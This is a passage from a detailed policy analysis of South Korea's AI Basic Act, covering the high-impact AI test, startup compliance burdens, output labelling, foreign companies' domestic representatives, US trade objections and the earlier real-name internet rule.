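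Under the guidelines, it also matters how much a human actually intervenes. Many companies would like to rely on this, because they can say that a person makes the final decision. Lee warns that this defence is weak if the person just copies the AI's ranking. A screen that gives staff only an approval button may even count against the company, because it creates a record that the human check was a formality.

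The ministry seems to give the human role more weight than Lee does. On the day the law took effect, the trade site KoreaTechDesk reported that the only systems meeting the threshold were Level 4 autonomous vehicles, which drive themselves under set conditions without a person ready to take over. The ministry's statement that it knew of no qualifying domestic service is consistent with that report if no such car was yet in regular service. But if a hiring tool falls outside the category whenever a manager signs off, the category covers very little, and a cautious lawyer will not advise a client to count on the ministry staying that lenient.

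A company has compliance costs even if the required check comes back negative. Lee tells companies to record which field they compared the system with and why they thought the harm was not serious. Without that record, a company cannot prove that it did the check.

### A bank's own AI and a score that staff consult

At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, described two cases that show where the test fails (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

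A bank might develop its own AI and use it to screen loan applications. Loan screening is on the Act's list, and a refusal can seriously affect the applicant. But the Act covers AI business operators, meaning companies that "provide" AI or products and services based on it. The bank could argue that it provides loans and uses the AI only internally, so it is neither a developer nor a company offering an AI service. If that argument held, the bank might have no duty to tell applicants about the AI.

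Kang said only that the wording allows this reading and that lawmakers should close the gap. The opposite reading is also possible, because a loan that depends on an AI's assessment is arguably a service that uses AI.

If the bank bought the same software from a startup, the startup would clearly be an operator. It would have to prepare the plans and records for high-impact AI and recover the cost in its price. A bank that accepted the narrow reading could avoid that cost by building the system itself, though the effect on applicants would be the same. Korean startups could therefore lose customers because of the ambiguity, even if nobody enforced the law.

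Large companies take the opposite view of the Act. In October the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, asked for 19 changes to it. The Busan Ilbo reported the complaint that the Act regulates AI used only inside a company in the same way as AI services for outside customers. Such complaints cast doubt on the bank's argument. Ten months after the law took effect, companies were still unsure whether it covered in-house AI.

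In Kang's other case, an AI system scores job or loan applicants, and an employee consults the score before deciding. The difficulty is determining how much the employee decides. A loan officer who overrides the AI's recommendation in 300 of 1,000 cases would plainly be exercising judgment, but if the officer overrides it in only two, the AI is in practice making nearly all the decisions. The degree of human involvement matters under the guidelines, but Kang thinks the criteria for such cases need to be clearer.

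A startup that sells the scoring tool has the further problem of classifying it before launch, when it does not yet know how closely each customer's staff will follow the scores. It can make the tool harder to follow blindly, for example by requiring the officer to write down a reason, but it cannot supervise the officer. Lee advises companies that buy AI to secure a contractual right to the developer's classification and the documents behind it. This helps the buyer but adds to the startup's paperwork.

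The table shows how the test applies to these cases and to the simpler ones above, assuming that the outside tools are Korean products sold to employers or banks.

| System | Is the company an operator? | Listed field? | Serious enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop's customer service chatbot | Yes | No | Does not matter |
| Tool that corrects typing errors in job applications | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
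| Tool that ranks job applicants | Yes | Yes | Probably, if staff follow the ranking |
| Bank's own AI for screening loans | Unclear | Yes | Probably, if the AI largely decides |
| Loan score that an employee consults | Yes | Yes | Depends on how far the score decides the outcome |

It is also unclear how far the listed fields extend. Kang asked whether loan screening extends to setting insurance premiums or automated share trading, and whether hiring extends to other personnel decisions. Lee had been more willing to include promotions. Kang said some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but may fall outside the statute. This is sensible management, but it means companies spend money on products the law may not cover.

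Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, that people can reasonably differ over what a "serious effect" is. Because the phrase determines who has duties, Sun wants the Assembly or the government to define it in binding law rather than leave it to a ministry notice. Companies could then better predict whether they have duties, though a binding definition is slower to change if it turns out to be wrong.

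### Asking the ministry

A company that can't decide how the law applies to its system may ask the science minister for a formal confirmation. The ministry opened an online window for these requests when the law took effect. It tells companies to assess the system themselves first and to apply only if they still need an answer. They must attach an overview of the product and its training data. Lee warns that a reply takes considerable time and that the ministry can extend it, so a company should allow for the wait in its launch schedule.

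Companies can also get quicker, less formal advice from the ministry's support desk. It aims to answer general questions within three days and questions that need legal review within 14, according to KPL's *Republic of Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law* (2026), which carries a report by the Korean news agency Yonhap. The advice is free, but the desk does not decide whether a system is high-impact. A startup with a hard case may wait two weeks for advice and still have to apply for a confirmation.

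Since July there has also been a similarly named procedure, created by an amendment, for confirming AI products and services in public procurement. 정 and 이 point out that it is unrelated to the high-impact test.

By late September 2026 the desk had received 461 online enquiries, according to 조. Of these, 212 concerned notices and labels and 117 concerned the high-impact test, together 71 percent of the total. Companies had complained about these same two subjects before the law took effect, and they still asked about them most eight months after the guidelines came out.

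The total is small, at fewer than three enquiries per working day. Most companies may have had no serious doubts, or they may have preferred not to ask. One startup representative told Asia Business Daily that having a support channel is quite different from submitting material to it, and that submitting is harder the smaller the company is. Startups were wary of giving the government internal information about their technology. The grace period probably also made asking less urgent.

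The number of formal confirmations was not publicly known by December 2026, so outsiders cannot tell how often the ministry has ruled on a system or how long it took. An early start would produce the legal certainty that officials promised if the ministry published many rulings. Each one would show other companies how the law applies, whereas private advice helps only the company that asked.

The state has also assigned few people to this work. At a parliamentary audit in October, the lawmaker Kim Sun-min disclosed that all eight employees who handle high-impact AI at the National Information Society Agency also have other duties. 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*, reports that the agency's plan put the share of this work at about 30 percent. If that is the share of each employee's time, the eight equal about 2.4 full-time staff. They are supposed to guide companies,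 support impact assessments and prepare inspections. The agency's head conceded that staffing was insufficient and promised to consider adding people.

### The survey behind the 98 percent

The most widely quoted evidence on startups comes from a report that Startup Alliance published on 3 December 2025, seven weeks before the law took effect. It surveyed 101 AI startups. Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"* gives three answers to the question of how ready they were:

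- 2 percent had drawn up a response plan and were preparing
- 48.5 percent did not know the details of the law and were not prepared
- 48.5 percent knew about the law but had not taken sufficient measures

In a sample of 101, these shares correspond to 2, 49 and 49 companies, which leaves one company unaccounted for. The 98 percent in the headline includes every company except the two with a plan. Press accounts describe this group as unprepared, or as lacking a response system or a formal compliance framework. Some of these companies had taken steps but judged them insufficient, and about half said they did not know the details.

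Companies also answered the survey before the government had finished the decree, so a complete plan would have been based on a draft. The survey is therefore better evidence of how little startups knew than of how hard the final rules are to follow.

Startup Alliance had also surveyed 101 AI startups online between 10 and 19 September for a separate report on what they wanted from AI policy, which describes its sample more fully. It reached companies through Remember, a business networking platform, and included any startup that develops or offers products or services using AI. Forty-six of them had raised at least 5 billion won (about $3.3 million), so many were past their earliest stage. It is not known whether the same companies answered the questions about the Act. If they did, they answered within days of the draft decree's publication on 8 September.

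Regulation was one of several concerns in the September answers. When asked which policy they hoped for most, 22.8 percent of the companies chose AI infrastructure, 20.8 percent regulatory reform and 18.8 percent investment and finance. When each company could name three priorities, regulatory reform fell to fourth place, behind finance, research support and access to data.

In the December report, companies also named the provision of the Act that would restrict them most. Certification of reliability and safety came first (27.7 percent), followed by transparency about training data (23.8 percent), the rules for high-impact AI (17.8 percent) and labelling (15.8 percent). Yet the Act does not require companies to obtain a certificate before they sell a product. Some founders seem to have feared a stricter law than the one the Assembly passed, and better information would have helped them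 more than an amendment.

When Startup Alliance asked why these provisions were a burden, companies most often blamed unclear standards. They didn't know how far the duty to notify users went, what counted as generative AI or which systems were high-impact. The organisation concluded that most found this uncertainty harder to deal with than the rules themselves. It campaigns for startups and has an interest in lighter rules, but this finding supports clearer rules, not necessarily fewer.

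Industry complaints about the rules continued after the guidelines were published. On 6 January, with the decree still unfinished, companies criticised the lack of detail at a National Assembly discussion held by Startup Alliance and the lawmaker Hwang Jeong-a, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act*. In July, Edaily, a business newspaper, reported that industry still had concerns about the criteria for high-impact AI. In September, AI regulation was again among Startup Alliance's concerns, according to Money Today's *From AI to entrepreneurial second chances... 12 startup issues* (2026).

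### The cost of labels

Many more companies have to label AI output than have to manage high-impact systems. Labelling is easy inside a chatbot but harder when customers export files.

A startup that makes short advertising videos may take the pictures from one company's model and the voice from another's, then cut everything in an ordinary editing program. Metadata that the first tool wrote into a file can disappear when the next tool converts the file to another format, and a screenshot does not contain the metadata at all. Marks hidden in the picture or the sound survive some of this, but the company that runs the model is usually in the best position to add them. Text is even harder to mark, because a short passage has little room for a hidden mark and anyone can delete a visible one.

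The Act allows an invisible mark on plainly artificial output, which would suit advertisers and artists who do not want a logo across their work. But critics told 조 that this option is nearly useless in practice because it must be accompanied by a text or voice notice.

A legal expert quoted in the same article thought it would be more efficient to move the duty from companies that use AI models to the developers of those models, who can build in an invisible mark. A Korean startup that rents its model from a large developer has little say in what marks the model adds.

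Two bills from July 2026 address these complaints. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes one by Kim Woo-young that would exempt simple editing help, such as generating a background or correcting colours. The other, by Ahn Cheol-soo, would require developers to add machine-readable marks and service companies to add labels that users can recognise. This bill would free startups from a technical task they often cannot perform, but it could also remove their option to use an invisible mark, the part of the present rule that creative companies like best.

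Game and content companies told KoreaTechDesk they also worry that visible labels could change how audiences see a work and lower its market value. A ministry official quoted by Yonhap answered critics by calling labels "the minimum safeguard" against abuses such as deepfakes. That argument is persuasive for a fake video of a politician but weaker for a cartoon background, which is unlikely to deceive anyone.

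In its December report, Startup Alliance recommended that labelling rules vary with the type of media and the level of risk. The Act already does this in part by treating realistic output more strictly. Finer distinctions would save some companies from adding pointless labels, but with each new category, companies would have another boundary to interpret.

### Paperwork or results

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, published in September 2025, made a more basic criticism that clearer definitions would not answer. It argued that the Act regulates how companies work when it should regulate how well their systems perform. Articles 33 to 35 require self-assessments, documents and risk reports. ITIF instead wanted each ministry to set measurable targets for AI in its field, and the Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science to design the tests.

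For example, the Act requires plans and records from the operator of a lending system. A performance rule might instead limit how often the system refuses applicants who would have repaid, and require testing to check that it stays within the limit. Under the present rule, a startup without a lawyer can be worse off than a competitor with a good legal department, even if the startup's system is more accurate.

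ITIF's *Korea's Basic AI Act Risks Stalling the Engine It Seeks to Build*, a column for a Korean technology publication, argues, "Results—not reports—should be the standard."

The principle is attractive but hard to apply to many of the systems on the statute's list. A bank rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and an employer doesn't learn how a rejected candidate would have performed. Ministries would also have to agree on what counts as a good result before anyone could test for it. Performance rules might not give startups more certainty either. A founder who has finished the required documents knows they have complied, but a system can miss a performance target months after launch.

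ITIF also objected to the definition of an AI system, which it thinks could cover even statistical models in a spreadsheet. It proposed covering only systems that use machine learning and whose parameters are unknown to the provider or the user. This would exempt much ordinary software, but also traditional credit scores whose weights the bank can read, even though a bank can deny the same person the same loan using either kind of system.

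The column also criticized the computing threshold for the most powerful models, because the computing power used in training is a poor guide to danger. It mistakenly presents the threshold as part of the test for high-impact AI, while ITIF's longer report correctly places it under the separate safety duties. The final decree weakens the objection, because computing power alone does not bring a model under those safety duties.

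The government is not known to have answered ITIF directly, but it has responded to industry in general. A ministry spokesperson promised a guidance platform and a support centre, said officials would keep looking for ways to lighten the burden, and said the grace period could be extended if conditions called for it, according to Ynetnews. The ministry has also suspended investigations for at least a year, except in cases of severe human rights violations or major harm to society, KoreaTechDesk reported. ITIF had asked for a grace period before fines, so the government's policy matches ITIF's advice on this point.

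These measures reduce the cost of making a mistake, but companies still have to do the paperwork. Lee writes in 정 that the government has postponed the penalties but not the duties. Before the law took effect, Startup Alliance similarly said that delayed investigations and small fines would not remove the regulatory risk. A startup that sells to a bank or a hospital may have to promise in its contract that it complies with the law, even before the ministry starts imposing fines.

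### Launches and investment

By December 2026, no Korean company was publicly known to have postponed or cancelled a launch because of the Act, though some delays would be expected if the costs were large. The reports describe caution earlier, during development. Jung Jooyeon, a senior expert at Startup Alliance, told Asia Business Daily in January that startups increasingly treat their technology as high-impact from the outset and develop it conservatively, so that the law won't put them out of business later.

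This is plausible, and it would be a loss if companies gave up useful products that the law does not restrict. But it's hard to verify, because companies don't announce products they never started. Some of the caution may also have led to better products. Jung was describing a tendency in the week the law took effect, before founders had seen how gently the ministry would apply it.

Investment figures may not show whether the law's burden makes investors pay less for startups, because the government increased its own AI spending at the same time. Its AI budget rose from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion won in 2026, according to ITIF. That increase of 6.8 trillion won, about $4.5 billion, could easily hide any effect of a law whose largest fine is 30 million won.

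Leaving out public money would not solve the problem, because subsidies also bring in some of the private money. State-backed funds invest early to share the risk and draw in private investors, according to Startup Alliance's September report. Public agencies that buy AI also raise the revenue of the startups that supply them, which makes those startups more attractive to investors. And investors everywhere have been putting money into AI, whether or not the country has an AI law.

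The Act itself authorises some of this support, so even a rise in investment caused by the Act would not necessarily show that regulation helped. South Korea could have spent the same money under a law that only promoted AI.

Comparing startup funding between fields within South Korea would be more informative than looking at the national total. If the duties deter investors, funding for AI startups in hiring, lending and health care should have grown more slowly since January 2026 than funding for those outside the listed fields. The comparison would need figures from before the law and would have to account for subsidies that favour particular industries. It would be of little use for measuring the effect of labelling, which affects startups in nearly every field.

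## Foreign companies and trade relations with the United States

Korean companies complain that the Act burdens them more than their foreign competitors, while American companies have said that it unfairly targets them, according to *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026). Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford University, thinks the law will displease Washington while the two governments are still negotiating over tariffs.

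Both complaints depend on which foreign companies the Act covers, and published accounts differ on this. According to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), the law applies to any AI system abroad that affects users or markets in South Korea, and the size thresholds apply only to the requirement to have a domestic representative. Mok, referring to companies large enough to need a representative, writes that only a few, such as Google and OpenAI, "fall into this category to be regulated", which could suggest that the Act exempts all the others.

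### Who is covered and who needs a representative

The statute supports Cooley's reading. Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that has such effects. Lee Su-kyung, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Yoon & Yang, wrote in a September 2026 guide that the law applies to a company that earns money from users in South Korea, even if it has no server or office there. The definition of an AI business operator, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, covers companies, organisations, government agencies and individuals, and does not mention nationality.

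A foreign company's size matters only under Article 36, which requires some companies to appoint a representative. Under Article 29 of the enforcement decree, a company must appoint one if it has at least 1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in AI revenue, or a million daily Korean users, or if it has been fined for defying a ministry order. The rest of the Act applies even to a foreign company that meets none of these criteria.

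The user threshold counts only people in South Korea, but the revenue thresholds are broader. Asia Economy reported that the ministry's September 2025 plans for the decree applied the 1 trillion won threshold to the sales of the foreign headquarters, following older Korean laws on networks and privacy. The ministry converts foreign revenue at the previous year's average exchange rate, so a fall in the won could push a company over a threshold even if its sales in dollars had not changed.

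Defenders of the Act tell foreign critics that few companies cross the thresholds. That may be true of the thresholds of 1 trillion won and one million users, but the 10 billion won threshold is only about $6.6 million. Many young AI companies earn that much, and Lee Su-kyung's summary of the decree includes no requirement that the money come from Korean customers. The ministry is not known to have published a list of the companies it thinks need a representative.

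### A service with 400,000 daily users

Suppose a company in Singapore runs an app that turns written descriptions into pictures, using a model that another company trained. It has 400,000 daily users in South Korea, no office there and no record of fines. It earned 9 billion won last year, all from the app.

| Duty | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that the app uses AI (Article 31) | Yes | The app is generative AI |
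| Label the pictures (Article 31) | Yes | People must be able to see the label on realistic pictures |
| Manage the risks of high-performance AI (Article 32) | No | The app does not meet the decree's three conditions |
| Check whether the app is high-impact AI (Article 33) | Yes | Every operator has to check |
| Keep risk plans and records for high-impact AI (Article 34) | No | Making pictures is not a listed field |
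| Appoint a domestic representative (Article 36) | No | The company is below every threshold |

The company is closer to needing a representative than it looks from its user count. With 400,000 users, it would reach the revenue threshold of 10 billion won by earning 25,000 won a year from each user, or about 2,100 won ($1.40) a month. An app with many paying users would therefore cross that threshold long before it had a million daily users in South Korea.

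According to Chambers, if the company left the labels off, the ministry could investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint, and order the company to correct the violation. It would have to send the order to Singapore. If the company ignored the order, the ministry could fine it up to 30 million won after the grace period ended. The company would then need a representative despite its size. If it did not appoint one, it would face another fine, which the decree sets at 20 million won whether the violation is the first or the third.

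The two fines total at most 50 million won, about $33,000. Even that would be hard to collect from a company with no property in South Korea, so the ministry would rely mostly on the company's wish to keep its Korean customers.

A representative would be of limited help in this case because its tasks all relate to high-performance or high-impact AI, and none concerns notices or labels. According to Lee Su-kyung, these tasks include checking that documents are accurate and current. Even if the app grew to ten million daily users, its representative would have no formal task connected with the app's main duties under the Act.

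The representative would at least give the ministry someone to contact. The representative must have an address in South Korea and be able to communicate with users and officials in Korean, but need not be a Korean national. The company must give the ministry the representative's contact details and post them online. If the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, the Act treats the violation as the company's own.

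In September 2025, ITIF proposed dropping the revenue and user thresholds and basing oversight of foreign companies on whether their systems are high-impact. This would fit the representative's tasks better. Under the present rule, a foreign hiring tool with 5 billion won in revenue and few Korean users needs no representative, even if it is used to decide who gets a job, while a harmless but popular picture app needs one. ITIF's proposal would also free most large American companies from having to appoint a representative, since almost no service now counts as high-impact.

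### The claim of reverse discrimination

Koreans often use the term "reverse discrimination" for rules that in practice burden domestic companies more than foreign ones. The text of the Act does not discriminate in this way. A Korean picture app has the same duties and faces the same maximum fines as one in Singapore, except that the duty to appoint a representative applies only to companies abroad.

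The complaint is more plausible as a prediction about enforcement. Officials can visit a company in Seoul, question its managers and collect a fine from it. A Korean startup also usually has most of its customers at home, so a public reprimand could hurt it far more than the fine. A competitor in Singapore may decide that the risk of a penalty is too small to bother with labels.

Foreign companies have been slow to appoint representatives and complete the filing, which gives this worry some support. By 7 August 2026, more than six months after the law took effect, Anthropic was the only foreign company that had done both, according to ZDNet Korea. Google had applied and was revising its papers, while OpenAI had not finished. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to ask about the delay and urge them to file.

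People in the industry told ZDNet Korea that the large companies may not have seen a formal contact as urgent because they had been discussing the Act with the ministry since before it took effect. They said some companies may also have been waiting to see whether the rules would change. A bill that Cho In-chul and other lawmakers introduced in May would require foreign companies that have a Korean subsidiary to choose it as their representative. Foreign companies would also have to name a person in charge and keep a permanent line of contact.

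It was also somewhat unclear which companies have to appoint a domestic representative. Article 36 covers companies without an address or office in South Korea, but several of the largest foreign companies have Korean subsidiaries. A ministry official told ZDNet Korea that the requirement depends on who actually runs the service, so a company that runs it from headquarters abroad may need a representative even if it has a subsidiary. A company could reasonably argue that its subsidiary counts as an office. The National Information Society Agency has commissioned a study to make the criteria more specific.

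These delays were in complying with a duty that Korean companies don't have, so they aren't evidence that foreign companies ignore the rules that bind both. Testing that would require comparing how popular Korean and foreign apps label their output, and nobody is known to have published such a comparison. The ministry is also deferring fines in all but exceptional cases during the grace period, so any advantage for foreign companies has come mostly from Korean companies complying voluntarily.

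Foreign companies have their own complaint about duplication, because other Korean laws also require them to have representatives. Son reported in Digital Today that OpenAI has appointed one under the privacy law. Lee (2026) reports in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* that companies including Apple, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI need one under the e-commerce law by 21 January 2027. This adds paperwork, but the EU AI Act also requires foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU.

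### Mok's trade argument and the network fee dispute

Mok's warning about the United States rests partly on the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. One aim of the plan is to get other countries to adopt the American "AI stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and software that an AI service needs. A Korean law that made it harder to sell these products would work against that aim, and Washington could use the tariff talks to press for changes to the law.

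Mok also sees a protectionist habit in Korean lawmaking and gives the dispute over network fees as an example. Under Korean rules, a telecom carrier that sends internet traffic to another carrier must pay that carrier. If Netflix kept its servers with KT and many of its viewers used SK Broadband, KT would owe SK Broadband money and want Netflix to cover the cost. Mok writes that foreign companies moved many of their servers to neighbouring countries without such charges, and that some analysts think Korean users got slower and less reliable service as a result.

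Korean carriers also want services such as Netflix and YouTube to pay them directly for using their networks. In April 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative complained that South Korea was the only country to impose such fees. According to The Korea Times (2026), the Korean presidential office replied that no law enforces them. Financial News (2026) adds that lawmakers have introduced several bills on these fees since 2020 but passed none.

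Foreign services may still pay Korean carriers under private contracts. But many Koreans think Korean companies are the ones treated unfairly. In the newspaper column *The United States Sets Its Sights on Korea’s AI Infrastructure*, Kim (2026) argues that Naver pays to use the networks while foreign companies do not. Here too, Korean and American companies each believe that the rules favour the other side.

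Unlike a compulsory network fee, which would transfer money from American companies to Korean carriers, the AI Basic Act does not make foreign companies pay Korean ones, and Naver has to label its output just as OpenAI does. The fee dispute still shows how closely Washington watches Korean digital policy, since USTR criticised the fee bills as early as 2022 even though none of them has become law.

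### What American companies and officials have objected to

American business groups objected to the AI Basic Act by name before it took effect. In August 2025, days before the Korean and American presidents met in Washington, several of them, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. CCIA's *Korea Digital Trade Multi association Letter to Sec. Lutnick* (2025) asked for a Korean commitment to delay implementing or enforcing the Act and to consult American companies more. The letter referred to the AI Action Plan and the export of the full American stack, so the industry was already making the connection that Mok makes.

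In October, CCIA (2025) included the draft enforcement decree in a list of measures that "unduly target and discriminate against U.S. firms". In its detailed comments on the draft, which were milder, CCIA objected to the transparency duties, the process for deciding what is high-impact, the requirements for impact assessments and imprecise definitions. Korean startups complained about several of the same things, which suggests the draft was unclear to everybody.

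BSA, an association of software companies, asked the ministry not to base the safety duties on computing power alone, and the final decree requires two further conditions. BSA also wanted companies to keep their safety documents and submit them only after an investigation into actual harm had begun, but operators of high-performance AI still have to report their results to the ministry. It also asked for an exemption for minor AI edits, a request that resembles Kim Woo-young's bill of July 2026.

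The Act took effect on schedule, but the grace period gave the American groups part of the delay they had asked for. The ministry included a grace period in the plans it presented in September 2025, a month after the letter to Lutnick. The timing doesn't prove that American pressure led to the grace period, since Korean companies also wanted more time.

After the Act took effect, American trade complaints concentrated on other Korean rules.

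| Date | Document | On the AI Basic Act | Other Korean measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Business groups' letter to Lutnick | Asks for a delay | Platform bills, map data |
| October 2025 | CCIA statement | Calls the draft decree discriminatory | Platform bills, internet interconnection, public cloud contracts, online content |
| November 2025 | Joint fact sheet of the two governments | Does not name it | Network fees, platform rules, data transfers |
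| March 2026 | USTR report on trade barriers | Not among the Korean barriers in published summaries | AI procurement, cloud security, encryption, location data, network fees, platform bill |
| November 2026 | CCIA statement | Does not name it | Public cloud contracts, competition enforcement, network fees, platform bill |

The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) is the closest thing to a promise on which Washington could base a complaint. It commits both governments to ensuring that American companies "are not discriminated against and do not face unnecessary barriers" in laws and policies on digital services. The clause gives network fees and platform rules as examples, so it could also cover AI rules, but the fact sheet mentions AI only as a field for investment and military cooperation.

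Korean officials answer such complaints by saying that their digital laws do not target any country or company. *美 301조 후속조치 앞두고…여한구, 워싱턴서 '통상 외교전'* (박, 2026) reports that trade minister Yeo Han-koo told Google, Apple, AWS and Qualcomm this in Washington in July 2026. The AI Basic Act's definition of an operator supports his claim about that law. But a law that names no nationality can still fall mainly on American companies, as a duty for the largest foreign AI companies does. The fact sheet also rules out unnecessary barriers, which can include rules that treat every company alike. South Korea's better defence is that Korean companies have the same main duties and that the additional duty for foreign ones costs little.

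The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) published its annual report on trade barriers on 31 March 2026, with a ten-page summary for South Korea, three pages longer than the year before. According to Asia Economy's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026), a new part on AI concerned public purchasing. In May 2025 the science ministry had let only Korean companies bid to supply advanced graphics chips and cloud services. USTR also objected that public bodies must buy network equipment with Korean encryption methods, which forces American suppliers to make a separate version for South Korea.

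Public Citizen, an American consumer group, points out that the same report lists the EU AI Act as a trade barrier. For South Korea, the group mentions only procurement. American officials are therefore willing to call an AI law a trade barrier, but they seem not to have done so with South Korea's. The Korean law may have worried them less because it has no bans and its fines are low.

The US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration writes about the Act in a quite different tone. It calls the Act "flexible but increasingly concrete", distinguishes it from the "more prescriptive" European model, and advises exporters to prepare notices in Korean and deal with the rules before launch. The agency wants American companies to sell more in South Korea, and it treats compliance as an ordinary part of doing business there.

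The objections to South Korea's map and platform rules involve larger commercial interests. The country had long restricted the export of detailed map data, which foreign companies need for navigation and other location services. According to USTR, it had not approved any permits to export location data by the end of 2025. It has since taken steps to allow exports of high-resolution map data, which CCIA welcomed in a statement of 17 November 2026. The platform bill would restrict in advance how large online platforms deal with other businesses, and American companies run several of the largest platforms.

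Penalties under Korean competition law are also far heavier than those under the AI Basic Act. In *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators*, Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim (2026) calculated that the average penalty for an American company from 2016 to 2025 was 21 times the average for a Korean one. Excluding cases about abuse of a dominant position, it was three times as high. The gap doesn't prove bias, because the American companies in such cases are often among the world's largest, and bigger sales usually lead to bigger penalties. The AI Basic Act, by contrast, sets the same maximum fine for companies of every size.

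### Tariffs and the date of the law

The tariff risk is real, but Washington has so far given other reasons for its tariffs. In March 2026 USTR opened an investigation of South Korea and other economies under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs in response to practices the United States considers unfair. Financial News reported that Koreans worried the investigation would spread to network fees, platform rules and cloud policy. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said he wanted results in digital disputes through negotiation but would use trade tools if necessary (Asia Economy's *U.S. Trade Representative* (2026)).

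In November, USTR proposed tariffs of up to 15 percent on Korean goods because of excess manufacturing capacity. Lee (2026), in *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*, reports that the rate could rise to 25 percent if consultations fail or South Korea does not keep its commitments. If Washington counts the digital clause of the fact sheet among those commitments, a dispute over technology laws could expose Korean exporters to the higher rate. But as of December 2026, no US trade measure was known to name the AI Basic Act.

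Acting early may even have protected the Act from this pressure. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, before President Trump returned to office and the tariff talks began. The platform bill was still pending when the two governments issued the fact sheet, and the Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Korean daily, expected the government and the ruling party to put it on hold as a result. Another country can stop a bill more easily than it can get a law repealed. But the platform bill also threatened American companies with much more than labels and paperwork, so Washington had a stronger reason to fight it.

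American companies may take more interest in the Act once the grace period ends, which could happen as early as January 2027. A fine for not appointing a representative would cost OpenAI or Google almost nothing, but it would give the US government a specific case to object to. If the ministry fined foreign companies for this but didn't fine Korean companies for unlabelled apps, it would be much easier to accuse South Korea of discrimination than it was in 2025.

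## Past Korean internet laws and the case for waiting

The risk of a trade dispute is only one part of the case that Mok made against the AI Basic Act on 3 February 2026, twelve days after it took effect. The broader argument is about going first, and it runs roughly like this:

1. The first country to regulate a technology can't observe how similar rules have worked elsewhere, so it is more likely to miss their side effects.
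2. South Korea has rushed into regulating the internet before and has paid for it.
3. Such mistakes are riskier for a middle power with a fairly small market.
4. South Korea should therefore be wary of aggressive AI rules.

Mok also sees no need to hurry. South Korea ranked fourth of 36 countries in Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool for 2024, and it is an important supplier of memory chips. These are signs of a strong industry, but they don't show how often AI harms people in South Korea, which is what the Act's protective duties are about.

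The second step is important because it supplies the evidence for the first. Mok's main precedents are a rule that made people identify themselves before posting online and a set of data laws from 2020. Mok also cites the dispute over network fees, but that dispute is about who pays for internet traffic and has little to do with regulating a new technology early.

### How the real-name rule began and grew

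From July 2007, large Korean websites had to verify users' identities before letting them post on message boards. Most sites asked for a name and a resident registration number, the 13-digit number that identifies each citizen, and a credit bureau checked that the two matched. Users could still post under a nickname, but the site had to keep their identifying data until six months after the post came down. A site that defied an order to comply risked a fine of up to 30 million won, the same maximum as under the AI Basic Act.

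The National Assembly introduced the rule in January 2007, after incidents around 2005 in which anonymous posters exposed and attacked individuals, according to *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*, the 2012 Constitutional Court of Korea ruling that ended it. An election law had contained a version for political websites since 2004, as Caragliano notes in *Real Names and Responsible Speech*. Mok dates the rule too late, to 2009, and traces it to the suicide of a famous actress after online bullying.

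In January 2009 the government extended the rule to any site with at least 100,000 daily users. It had previously covered portals with at least 300,000 and news sites with at least 200,000. The number of sites covered rose from 37 in 2008 to 153 in 2009.

The government was already pressing more sites to verify their users before the actress, Choi Jin-sil, died on 2 October 2008. It had been doing so since that year's mass protests against American beef imports, which had spread largely online. *Korea, Republic of*, by the digital rights group Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, presents the lower threshold as a response to those protests. The Act, as amended in June 2008, already allowed a threshold of 100,000 users. Mok's version is understandable given the timing, since the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), then the telecommunications regulator, had announced the wider rule by the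 day after Choi's death, as Kim (2008) reported in *More Limits Planned on Internet Anonymity*. Her death did prompt a separate bill to punish online slander, which failed, according to KEI's *Calls to Ban Anonymous Online Comments Contradict Court Precedent*.

The government widened a rule that had already been running for a year and a half, and did so while facing heavy criticism online. Mok instead describes lawmakers hurrying into an untested rule after a tragedy. These corrections change the lesson of the precedent, because foreign experience might not have stopped a government with a political interest in tracing its critics.

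### The data theft of 2011

In July 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two sites run by SK Communications. South Korea had about 49 million people at the time. AP's *SKorea* (2011) lists names, mobile phone numbers, passwords and national identification numbers among the stolen data.

Mok treats the theft as a consequence of the rule, as others did at the time. Korea Information Society's *South Korea dropping real-name internet ID system* (2011) relayed a report that websites demanded registration numbers because of the 2007 rule. Inside Privacy, an American law firm's blog, said the rule "only made the breach worse" (*South Korea Plans to End Requirements for Internet Users to Use Their Real Names*).

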